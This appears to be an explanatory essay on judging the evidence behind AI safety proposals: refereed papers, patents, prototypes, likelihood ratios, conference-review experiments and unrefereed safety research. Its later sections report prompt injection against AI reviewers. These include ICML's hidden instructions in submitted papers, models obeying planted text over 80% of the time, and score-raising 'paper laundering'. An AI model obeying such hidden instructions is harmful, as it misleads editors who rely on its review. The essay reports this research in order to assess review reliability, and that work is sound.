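# Judging the Evidence for an AI Safety Proposal: Refereed Papers, Patents, Experiments and Working Prototypes

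## What is being judged, and what is offered as support

A proposal for a safe AI system consists of a design or method and the claim that a system made that way would be safe. Universities, companies, state agencies and lone inventors produce such proposals. Some would add a filter to an existing chatbot, while others would rebuild the system entirely so that a mathematical proof or a fixed set of permissions keeps it from doing harm. Many have not been built. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, puts most of the solutions it discusses very low on the scale of "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to rate how close an idea is to working in the field.

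Someone has to decide how far to believe the claims made for an AI safety design. A foundation has to choose which designs to fund, and an engineer may have to choose between two architectures before either exists. Proposers usually offer a mix of evidence, such as an article, a patent number, a video and perhaps a table of test results. All of it can be genuine and still support some claim other than the one the reader needs to judge.

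### The kinds of support

| Kind of support | What it is | What must have run |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | A paper in a periodical, normally refereed: independent experts assessed it before the editors accepted it | Nothing |
| Refereed conference paper | A full paper that a conference accepted after the same kind of assessment; in computer science, often the main form of publication | Nothing |
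| Workshop paper | A short paper, often on unfinished work, for a small meeting attached to a conference; refereeing is usually lighter | Nothing |
| Invited talk | A talk by a speaker whom the organisers picked; nobody need have assessed its content | Nothing |
| Preprint | A paper that its authors made public before, or without, refereeing | Nothing |
| Patent | A right, which a state grants for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in return for a public description of it | Nothing |
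| Experiment | A trial in which researchers run something under stated conditions and measure the outcome | The part under test |
| Demonstration | A showing of a system on cases that its makers chose | Whatever the makers show |
| Working prototype | A running version of the whole design, at reduced scale or quality, that others could test | The whole design |

Six of the nine kinds of support, from the journal article down to the patent, can exist without anyone having run anything. If a paper reports an experiment, the reader has two items of support, the experiment and the paper's acceptance, and should weigh them separately, especially since referees miss a good deal. A system is unbuilt if its parts have never run together, even if some of them exist. An unbuilt system can have every kind of support in the table except the one in the last row.

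A document's publication type is a weak guide to how seriously specialists take it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They excluded workshop papers and keynotes but accepted preprints. Of the 112 studies they kept, 40 were journal articles, 35 were preprints and 31 were conference papers. They also scored every study on eleven questions, only one of which was about the quality of the venue.

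### Five claims that proposals run together

"This design would give us safe AI" sounds like one claim. It contains at least five:

1. The design is coherent. Its parts fit together on paper, and the argument for safety follows from the stated assumptions.
2. It can be built, with technology and money that exist or soon will.
3. It performs as well as rival systems, so that people would have a reason to use it.
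4. It is safe in the conditions tested.
5. It stays safe when the system becomes more capable, or when conditions change.

The textbook's own list of requirements partly overlaps with these claims. CeSIA says that a way of aligning AI with human intentions has to keep working as the system grows more intelligent and hold up in novel situations and under attack. It also has to cost developers little enough that they adopt it, and be feasible with foreseeable technology. The first two requirements concern lasting safety, cost bears on the comparison with rivals, and feasibility is the claim that the method can be built. Tests show safety in the tested conditions, which the list understandably omits, since nobody wants only that.

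*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in. This suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that it keeps driving in the same sort of environment. Once the car is on sale, however, other drivers may get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. The test record would still be strong evidence that the car was safe in the conditions tested, but rather weak evidence that it is safe on the road, because the traffic has changed even though the car has not.

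An honest statement of what a test found therefore includes the test's conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when it receives only text inputs, drawn from internal data sources, and is used by authorised employees. The risk is that the press release will call the system safe and omit those conditions. Comparisons have a similar weakness. The same review found that studies often argued that a new method was "no worse than" a baseline (the simpler or existing method it was compared with) without establishing how safe the baseline was.

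### Readers who cannot check the work

Some support is about the system itself, such as test results or a proof that the reader can follow line by line. Other support is about the people who have looked at the system. For example, referees accepted the paper, a patent examiner allowed the application, or organisers invited the speaker. These credentials are evidence that someone competent has checked the system.

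*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper that argues for a family of designs but does not test any of them. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. That is a fair reason to spend an afternoon on the idea, but it is no substitute for a test.

A reader who can check the work has little need of credentials. Most readers can't, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up their predicament. He asked how a novice, while remaining a novice, could be justified in trusting one supposed expert over another. The trouble is that much of an expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice has no means of assessing. Goldman lists five things the novice can go on instead:

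- the arguments that the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge the experts' competence
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Formal credentials are one kind of appraisal. Goldman was thinking of degrees and professional accreditation, which are awarded to a person. A refereed paper or a granted patent is narrower evidence, because it shows only that one document satisfied an assessor on the question the assessor had to answer. Goldman also points out that American courts rely on peer review, but cautiously. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, peer review and publication have together been one of four criteria for admitting scientific testimony, none of which is necessary or sufficient.

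Interests are often the easiest of the five for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Money may not have biased anyone's judgement, since companies might sponsor studies of the more promising drugs, but a reader would still want to know who paid. People who propose AI systems commonly hold the patent, run the company or need the next grant.

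Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a statement that is esoteric today can become one that anybody can check. Most people have no idea which repair will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can watch the mechanic make the repair, feel the cold air, and tell that the mechanic knew. Nobody can check an unbuilt AI system this way. Even once a system is built, some claims about it can be checked sooner than others. Anyone can see that it runs and does useful work, but outsiders can settle the claim that it will not fail badly in conditions nobody has met yet mainly by seeing it turn out false.

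Levy (2024) raises a serious objection to the whole approach in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and that these are the right criteria, but denies that they give a novice a starting point for deciding whom to trust. A well-prepared debater will outshine a true expert who debates badly. To tell whether experts agree for good reasons or merely defer to one another, a person must know how much deference is normal in that field, and a novice doesn't. On his account, the criteria only let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

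This seems right, and the problem is worse for some readers than others. Someone who already has grounds to trust a particular conference, or an engineer they have known for years, can extend that trust to work the conference accepts or the engineer endorses. A reader new to AI safety cannot tell a demanding workshop from one that accepts everyone, so a longer list of credentials gives them little more reason to trust the proposal.

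### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Whatever the support is, the reader can put the same two questions to it. How probable is it that this evidence would turn up if the claim were true? How probable is it if the claim were false? The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. It goes into a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

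The prior odds are the odds the reader gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should become afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose a reader gives a design an even chance of being coherent, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. An outside engineer spends a week with the description and reports no fatal flaw. The reader estimates that the engineer would report this 90% of the time for a coherent design and 30% of the time for an incoherent one, because some flaws are hard to spot. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability of coherence rises from 50% to 75%.

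The engineer's week of work slightly raises the probability that the design would stay safe in a far more capable system. Suppose the reader thinks that one in ten coherent designs would stay safe, and no incoherent ones. Before the report, the probability of lasting safety was a tenth of 50%, or 5%. Afterwards it is a tenth of 75%, or 7.5%. The increase comes entirely from coherence becoming more likely. The one-in-ten estimate hasn't changed, and it won't if engineers examine only coherence. Even if a hundred of them established for certain that the design was coherent, the probability of lasting safety would be only 10%.

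The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, too rough to defend to two digits. The calculation is useful because it makes people consider how the evidence would look if the claim were false, a question that enthusiasts and proposers both tend to skip.

Goldman applies the ratio to agreement between experts. When a second expert agrees with the first, the novice gains evidence only if the second was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. A disciple who believes whatever a guru believes adds nothing. A colleague who agrees with the guru 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the general principle behind this argument is not always true and that the formal case for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He accepts, however, that counting heads is often a bad idea,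 which is enough to justify the practical warning that dependent credentials provide less support than the same number of independent ones. A reader therefore cannot simply multiply their ratios together.

Dependence of this kind is easy to miss. The British government's research agency, ARIA, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". This state funding is not an independent endorsement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because the paper's first author gave ARIA as his affiliation and another author, Nora Ammann, now directs the programme. ARIA's backing still counts as some support, since the agency had its own reasons and procedures.

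The same test applies to discouraging news. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to mathematical tools, and had turned from the gatekeeper towards making society more resilient. Her reasons were that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. This is bad news for adoption, but both developments were about as likely whether or not a gatekeeper would be safe, so the ratio for the safety claims is close to 1.

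### The gated planner

In this invented example, a research group proposes the "gated planner", an AI system in three parts. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, generates plans. A world model predicts how each plan would change the system's surroundings. A verifier checks those predicted effects and blocks any plan that would do harm.

The authors support the proposal with a granted patent, a workshop talk by one of them, a paper published at a refereed conference, and a recorded demonstration. In the paper, the verifier, tested alone, made no errors on 3,000 simulated plans, but nobody has run the whole system.

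The patent grant, the place on the workshop programme and the acceptance of the paper are credentials. The result on 3,000 plans is evidence only about the verifier, which was tested without the language model that would write the real plans or the world model that would predict their effects. The recording is evidence of whatever it shows, but it cannot show all three parts working together. None of these items compares the gated planner with a rival.

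Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs of this kind, built from a world model, a verifier and a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The gated planner needs a specification too, though it is left implicit in the word "harm". Somebody has to write it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. Even a faultless verifier could pass a dreadful plan if the definition of harm left out what made the plan dreadful.

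Good results for the world model may also mislead. Yu (2026), in the literature review *Towards Safe World Models*, holds that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems in which a language model plans and acts, finds weaknesses at each stage of such a pipeline. The specification may not mean what its writers intended, the verification may rely on an inaccurate model, and blocking individual unsafe actions may not ensure that the task as a whole is safe.

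*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system similar to the gated planner. A language model writes a plan in a formal language, an automated verifier checks the plan before any step runs, and a monitor checks each step as it comes up. One rule, for an airline, forbids cancelling a reservation without first checking whether any of the flights has already flown, and the verifier rejects any plan that omits this check. On 207 tasks, with four different language models, the system never broke a rule, while the best competing method kept to the rules 93% of the time. The system also completed more of the tasks than the best competitor, by 5 to 44 percentage points depending on the model and the set of tasks.

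That is good evidence that people can build a system of roughly this kind, and that it can outperform its rivals. The share of tasks completed is stronger evidence than the perfect score, because the design didn't guarantee a good completion rate. A violation means a step that breaks a written rule, and the monitor blocks every such step, so the score should be perfect if the software works at all. To get the rules right, He and colleagues had a language model draft them, then checked by hand, clause by clause, that nothing in the airline's policy was missing. They could do this because an airline has a policy, and because a booking tool does a small number of things that a person can write down. The gated planner would need a definition of harm in place of the policy and a world model in place of the tool descriptions, and both would have to cover any plan the language model might produce.

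## Refereed papers and conference presentations

In the invented example of the gated planner, a refereed conference accepted the authors' paper on their verifier. A few specialists therefore read the paper and recommended it, which is some evidence in its favor. The strength of that evidence depends on what referees do with a paper and how often a different set of referees would have rejected it.

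### What referees do

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form that reviewers filled in for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers summarised the paper, assessed its originality, quality, clarity and significance, commented on how well the authors had dealt with its limitations, and scored it from 1 to 10. They also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Those who chose 3 declared that they were "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Only those who chose 5 declared that they had checked these carefully. The form had no question about whether reviewers had run the authors' code.

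Referees seldom rerun the experiment. They read the paper, question the authors and compare the work with what others have published. They do this unpaid and for several papers at once. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), most reviewers for the 2014 NeurIPS meeting had four papers. If a table shows that a verifier made no errors on 3,000 plans, a referee can ask how the authors chose the plans and whether the comparison is fair, but will normally take the number itself on trust. Other people may repeat the experiment later, which is called replication.

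Careful reading catches serious mistakes, but not reliably. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, the committees sometimes disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Referees also miss mistakes that would take minutes to check. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI's use in research, cites work that found references to non-existent papers in articles that had passed review at leading venues.

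### Two refereed papers

Refereeing can make a paper clearer, as it did for the one on DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Nature* published the paper in 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. After the referees' comments, the DeepSeek team toned down wording that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data they had trained it on and its safety. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, welcomed the precedent because it is hard for outsiders to judge the risks of such systems if developers don't share their process.

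Many questions remained open after peer review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* was written by someone who had published a commentary on the R1 study. In it, they objected that the training data disclosure was still opaque, that others would struggle to reproduce the work, and that the safety evaluations were limited. The referees may still have done a good job. They can make authors describe their safety tests more fully, but the authors still choose the tests and run them.

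*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (*Philosophies*, 2021) proposes to establish the safety of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with interactive proofs, a mathematical technique in which a weak "verifier" questions a more powerful and possibly dishonest "prover". Unlike R1, which was a working model, AGI did not exist when the referees read the article.

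In one of its examples, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two wallets is red and the other green. The verifier puts the wallets behind her back, randomly swaps them or leaves them in place, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who cannot see the difference guesses right half the time, and so passes *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. That is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and negligible after a hundred. If the prover is right every time, the verifier becomes almost certain that the wallets differ in a way she cannot see.

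The mathematics of interactive proofs is well established, but applying it to AGI safety is difficult. The colour-blind verifier can check the prover's answers because she knows whether she swapped the wallets. To question an AGI in the same way, people would need questions about its safety whose answers a weaker party could check. The article leaves three steps towards this as future work, and they look like most of the problem: identifying a property to prove, such as agreement with human values; finding or inventing a proof method for it; and developing a representation of the property that the method can handle. The article also concedes that the field has no precise definition of "safety".

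*Philosophies* received the article on 25 July 2021 and accepted a revised version on 2 October. The referees could judge whether the argument was coherent, but they could not test whether an AGI would be safe. It is accurate to cite the article as refereed work on provably safe AGI, but the refereeing supports only the first of the five claims, that the design is coherent, and that claim depends on the steps still to be worked out.

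### Which venues check most

The usual forms of publication and presentation can be put in a rough order, from the most checking to the least:

1. **Journal article.** An editor chooses referees for the particular paper. They can demand changes and look at the revised version before the editor accepts it.
2. **Full paper at a leading computer science conference.** Referees assess the whole paper. At NeurIPS in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews before the authors replied, the authors had a week to respond, and the conference accepted about a quarter. The timetable usually leaves no room for a second round.
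3. **Workshop paper.** Somebody has usually refereed it, but less thoroughly.
4. **Invited talk.** There may have been no check at all.

This order reflects how the venues usually work, and the top two places are close. A leading conference can easily be more demanding than a minor journal, and it isn't necessarily faster. NeurIPS took four months over its 2021 submissions, compared with the ten weeks at *Philosophies*. Outside computer science, organisers often accept conference talks based on a short abstract, so an ordinary talk there may belong near the bottom of the list.

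Proposers can mislead readers without lying, because "presented at NeurIPS" can describe a main conference paper, a workshop poster or an invited talk. Readers should look for the paper in the main proceedings and, if it isn't there, treat the work as a workshop paper or a talk.

### The same papers, judged twice

NeurIPS has twice measured how far acceptance depends on who happens to do the reviewing. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme in 2014, sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two committees working independently. Of these, 166 papers completed the process:

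| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 refused** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. That rate makes them look more consistent than they were, because both rejected most papers and so could easily agree on rejections. Anyone relying on a published paper wants to know what share of the papers accepted by one committee the other would have rejected.

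Eric Price's blog post *the nips experiment* (2014) set off a public argument about exactly this, and the figures that went round were alarming. *The negative impacts of random conference decisions* (2014), written within days, put the share at 57%. Figures of this size come from a short calculation. Let *a* be the share of papers that each committee accepts, and *d* the share on which they disagree. Half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second refused, so the share of the first committee's acceptances that the second would refuse is

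*d* / 2*a* = 0.259 / (2 × 0.225) ≈ 58%

if each committee accepts 22.5% of papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would disagree on

2*a*(1 − *a*) = 2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

of them, so the real committees did better than chance, though by less than the community had hoped.

The algebra is right, but the acceptance rate it uses is roughly that of the whole conference. The two committees in the experiment accepted a larger share, 43 and 44 of the 166 papers, or about 26%. With that rate, the formula gives 49%. The table gives the same answer directly, since the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers the first accepted, and the first rejected 22 of the 44 the second accepted. The better figure for 2014 is therefore about half. Cortes and Lawrence point out this difference in rates, and warn that with so few accepted papers the true share could be anywhere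 from about 36% to 62%.

The 2021 repeat was five times as large. Beygelzimer and colleagues had two committees judge the same 882 papers, without telling them that any paper was being judged twice. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random acceptance at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% expected by chance. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%.

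Some of this disagreement was over close decisions. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if one discounts the cases in which a committee had marked its own decision as close. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed some of the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper had been borderline, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

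Special honours were even less dependable. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", and only 3 papers were on both lists. The choice depends partly on what a broad audience will enjoy, so a spotlight at a conference like this adds very little to the evidence that acceptance already provides.

These experiments are old by the standards of the field. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to simulate second committees at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, for every year from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. When Huang tried the method on the 2021 experiment, it somewhat underestimated the disagreement between committees, so the true ICLR figures may well be a little higher.

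Agreement between committees would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference that accepts whichever papers have the most references, which would be consistent but useless. They used citations as a rough test of whether reviewers were right. Among accepted papers from 2014, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, the correlation was weak (0.22). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. The difference may be partly an artefact, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Citations also measure influence, and an unsound paper can be influential.

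### What acceptance is worth

Nobody knows how often referees accept sound papers or how often they accept unsound ones, so any likelihood ratio has to be calculated from assumed rates. Suppose that half of the papers submitted to a conference are sound, in the sense that their evidence supports their main claim, and that the conference accepts 30% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones. It then accepts 22.5% of all submissions, which is about the rate at NeurIPS. The likelihood ratio for acceptance is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2. A reader who gave the paper a 50% chance of being sound before learning of its acceptance should now put the odds at 2 to 1, or 67%.

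A more optimistic reader could assume acceptance rates of 40% for sound papers and 5% for unsound ones. The conference would still accept 22.5% overall, but the ratio would be 8, and the probability of soundness would rise to 89%. The NeurIPS experiments don't show which reader's assumptions are correct, because they measured whether committees agreed with each other, not whether the committees were right. A ratio nearer to 2 seems more plausible, because referees also reward novelty and importance, which an unsound paper can have, and many declare on the form that they haven't checked the details.

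On the first set of assumptions, the ratio for a rejection is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. This lowers a 50% chance to 45%, so one rejection is weak evidence against a paper. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other venues, many of them leading ones. A reader who sees one acceptance usually can't tell how many rejections came before it.

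Acceptance by an undemanding venue has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a workshop accepts 85% of sound papers and 75% of unsound ones, the ratio is 1.13, and acceptance raises a 50% chance that a paper is sound to 53%.

These ratios all apply to claims the paper makes. For the gated planner, acceptance modestly raises the probability that the verifier's test was reasonable and that the authors described it properly. The referees had no test of the whole system to assess. If the proposers' website calls the gated planner "peer-reviewed safe AI", a reader who checks the paper probably won't find that claim.

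Published reviews are often better evidence than acceptance alone. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts, and ICLR makes its reviews public too. A reader can see whether the referees understood the method, what worried them, and whether the authors had a good answer. Reading the reviews takes half an hour and can let the reader follow the argument for a paper instead of relying on its acceptance.

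### AI-written papers and reviews

The calculation so far assumes that people with relevant knowledge read the paper, which has become less safe to assume. AAAI, a large general conference on AI, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that it needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times the previous number. A committee that grows this fast is bound to include many people with little experience of reviewing. The chairs of NeurIPS report in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that they had to deal with grossly negligent reviewers, fake reviewer accounts and "collusion rings", in which reviewers do favours for each other's papers.

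Many reviewers have let a chatbot write their reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) estimated that AI fully wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 (15,899 reviews). Pangram sells the AI-detection software used for this estimate, and the software's error rates are Pangram's own figures. But when Pangram ran the software on the conference's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, it flagged none as fully AI-written. The estimate is therefore probably about right, though an independent check would be welcome.

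Emi also found that scores tended to be higher when reviewers had relied more on AI. If that leniency extends to unsound papers, the likelihood ratio for acceptance falls. Three referees who paste a paper into the same chatbot also provide something closer to one opinion than three, and may well agree with each other more than three careful readers would. A future experiment with two committees could then show less disagreement because both had consulted the same model.

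The organisers of ICML, a third leading conference, set a trap for such reviewers in 2026, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Some reviewers had agreed to use no language model at all. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They had drawn the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by chance. The trap caught 506 reviewers, who had submitted 795 offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews. It could catch only careless reviewers, since anyone who knew of the trick could get round it.

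ICML requires every paper to have a designated "reciprocal reviewer", normally one of its authors, who reviews other submissions in return. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken a reviewing rule. These rejections are therefore no evidence about the quality of the papers.

In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, Ben Recht calls the episode a farce. He writes that programme committees in computer science used to be small groups who met and discussed every paper, but have become bureaucracies whose rules make reviewing mechanical enough for a machine to do. He describes the papers that ICML accepts as a random subset. His complaint about scale is fair, but "random" goes too far, at least on the evidence from NeurIPS, where a second committee rejected half of the papers the first had accepted. A committee choosing at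 random would have rejected three-quarters of them.

AI can also write the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an experiment with the AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up research without human help. With the organisers' agreement, its makers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The makers withdrew it as planned, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The workshop rejected the other two, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

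One workshop paper out of three is a modest success, and it dates from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do. But it does mean that readers can no longer rely on a competent-looking paper as evidence that somebody worked on the problem for months. It was once fair evidence of that, whatever the referees thought of the paper. ICLR has announced that it now rejects papers that make extensive use of a language model without disclosing it, partly because such papers often contain false claims and invented references.

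### AI as the referee

An AI review isn't necessarily a bad one. In a trial for its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers. The system examined each paper in stages. In the stages on evaluation and correctness, it could run code to test the mathematics and snippets of the authors' code, which few human referees attempt. The reviews cost less than a dollar a paper.

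Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Nearly half of the responding reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. The respondents were self-selected. Authors favored the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps only because they liked getting detailed advice.

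King and Worthington (2026) make a much stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, and their comparison is a harder test for the AI. They took 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays chosen experts well to write constructive reviews, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. A model from another company, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews the AI wrote. The AI reviews did better on every criterion, cited no invented sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

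Earlier results had been mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which the human reports contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite one at a cardiology journal, where editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Models have improved quickly, which may explain part of the difference. The main limit on the new result is that the Harvard reviewers were advising authors on how to improve a draft, not deciding whether to approve it, and the authors had no reason to deceive them.

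Authors do have a reason to manipulate reviews that decide acceptance, and here the evidence is much less favourable to AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author asks a language model to rewrite a paper once, with no hidden instructions and no change to the research. This raises AI reviewers' scores, and no conference currently forbids it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models can also be manipulated by a cruder method, planting instructions in the paper. ICML's trap depended on the same weakness. In trials just before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, although adding a harmless phrase is a smaller departure from a reviewer's task than praising a bad paper.

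The effect is also erratic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared several AI reviewing systems on papers with planted text meant to influence them. The system whose scores moved least on average still had a standard deviation of 2.46 points in those changes when a separate model did the scoring, so scores for individual papers could change a lot even though the average change was small. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the organisers of Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI systems as their main authors, nonetheless let AI scores determine which papers advanced.

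These findings are compatible, because an AI reviewer can give excellent advice on an honest draft and still be easy to fool when the author tries to. Someone assessing a safety proposal can now get such a review in minutes, and its objections are useful because the reader can check each one against the paper. The overall score deserves much less weight, since the proposer can run the same model beforehand and keep rewriting until the score goes up.

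## Safety research that has not been refereed

Much AI safety research is never refereed. Researchers post it on a forum, a preprint server or their employer's website, sometimes within days of finishing. This is partly because of where they work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has been moving from universities to AI companies and non-profits, which have more money and work faster. Transformer is an online publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the groups in the article.

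Some of the work also fits no existing venue. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a forum post, gives the example of *Logical Induction*, a long mathematical paper on assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Proposals for unbuilt systems often have the same problem, because they consist mostly of argument and have no benchmark results for a conference to compare with others.

### What checks it gets instead

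Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, a public forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. This screens authors but not individual posts. Posts are checked only through readers' comments, which can be detailed, quick and expert, but a post may receive none. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a refereed journal that opened in 2026, say that deep expert review is often missing for all but the most popular unrefereed work. A commenter on *online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*, who claimed to be near the top of LessWrong's hierarchy, found it very discouraging to get no response to a post and assumed that others had it worse.

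A lack of criticism is weak evidence that a post is sound if few qualified people have read it. Suppose that, for this reason, 90% of sound posts and 80% of unsound ones attract no serious objection. The absence of objections is then almost no evidence of soundness, about as little as acceptance by an undemanding workshop. The evidence is stronger if twenty specialists have argued over a post for a month and every serious objection has been answered. If 60% of sound posts and 15% of unsound ones would pass that test, the likelihood ratio is 4, and passing it raises a 50% chance of soundness to 80%.

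Authors may also have shown a draft to colleagues. In the discussion under *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, the journal's proposer says the only real peer review he sees for this kind of research, by people who know the subject, happens in comments on private documents. Outsiders can't read those comments. They can see whom the authors thank, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone saw a draft, not that they approved of it.

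Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server whose moderators check whether a submission is on topic and resembles scholarship, not whether it is correct. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had refereed and accepted them. Refereeing by a workshop does not normally count. arXiv made the change because language models had made such papers quick to write and hundreds were arriving every month. It described this as stricter use of its existing rules, under which moderators had accepted such papers at their discretion. It still takes ordinary research papers without refereeing.

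arXiv's rule on position papers affects safety proposals because many of them are position papers, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was in 2024. A similar paper written today may have to appear first on a forum or a personal website, so its absence from arXiv is only weak evidence against it. Its presence there doesn't prove that anyone refereed it, since moderators decide what counts as a position paper.

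### Paying outsiders to read it

A funder who wants a better check can commission one. The best-known case in AI safety is from 2016, when the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding whether to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI did mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason, much of it outside the usual journals. Open Philanthropy asked its own technical advisers and several outside academics to assess some of MIRI's recent papers.

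Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the work under review with what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It also doubted, more tentatively, that MIRI's research agenda would do much to reduce the risks from advanced AI. MIRI's researchers disagreed with Open Philanthropy about the agenda's value. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 and published its reservations.

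A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly had very favourably reviewed *Logical Induction*, which MIRI released in September 2016. A verdict on three or four papers is poor evidence about the next one, though the 2016 reviewers may have been right about the papers they read. A reader who cites either review should therefore say which papers it covered.

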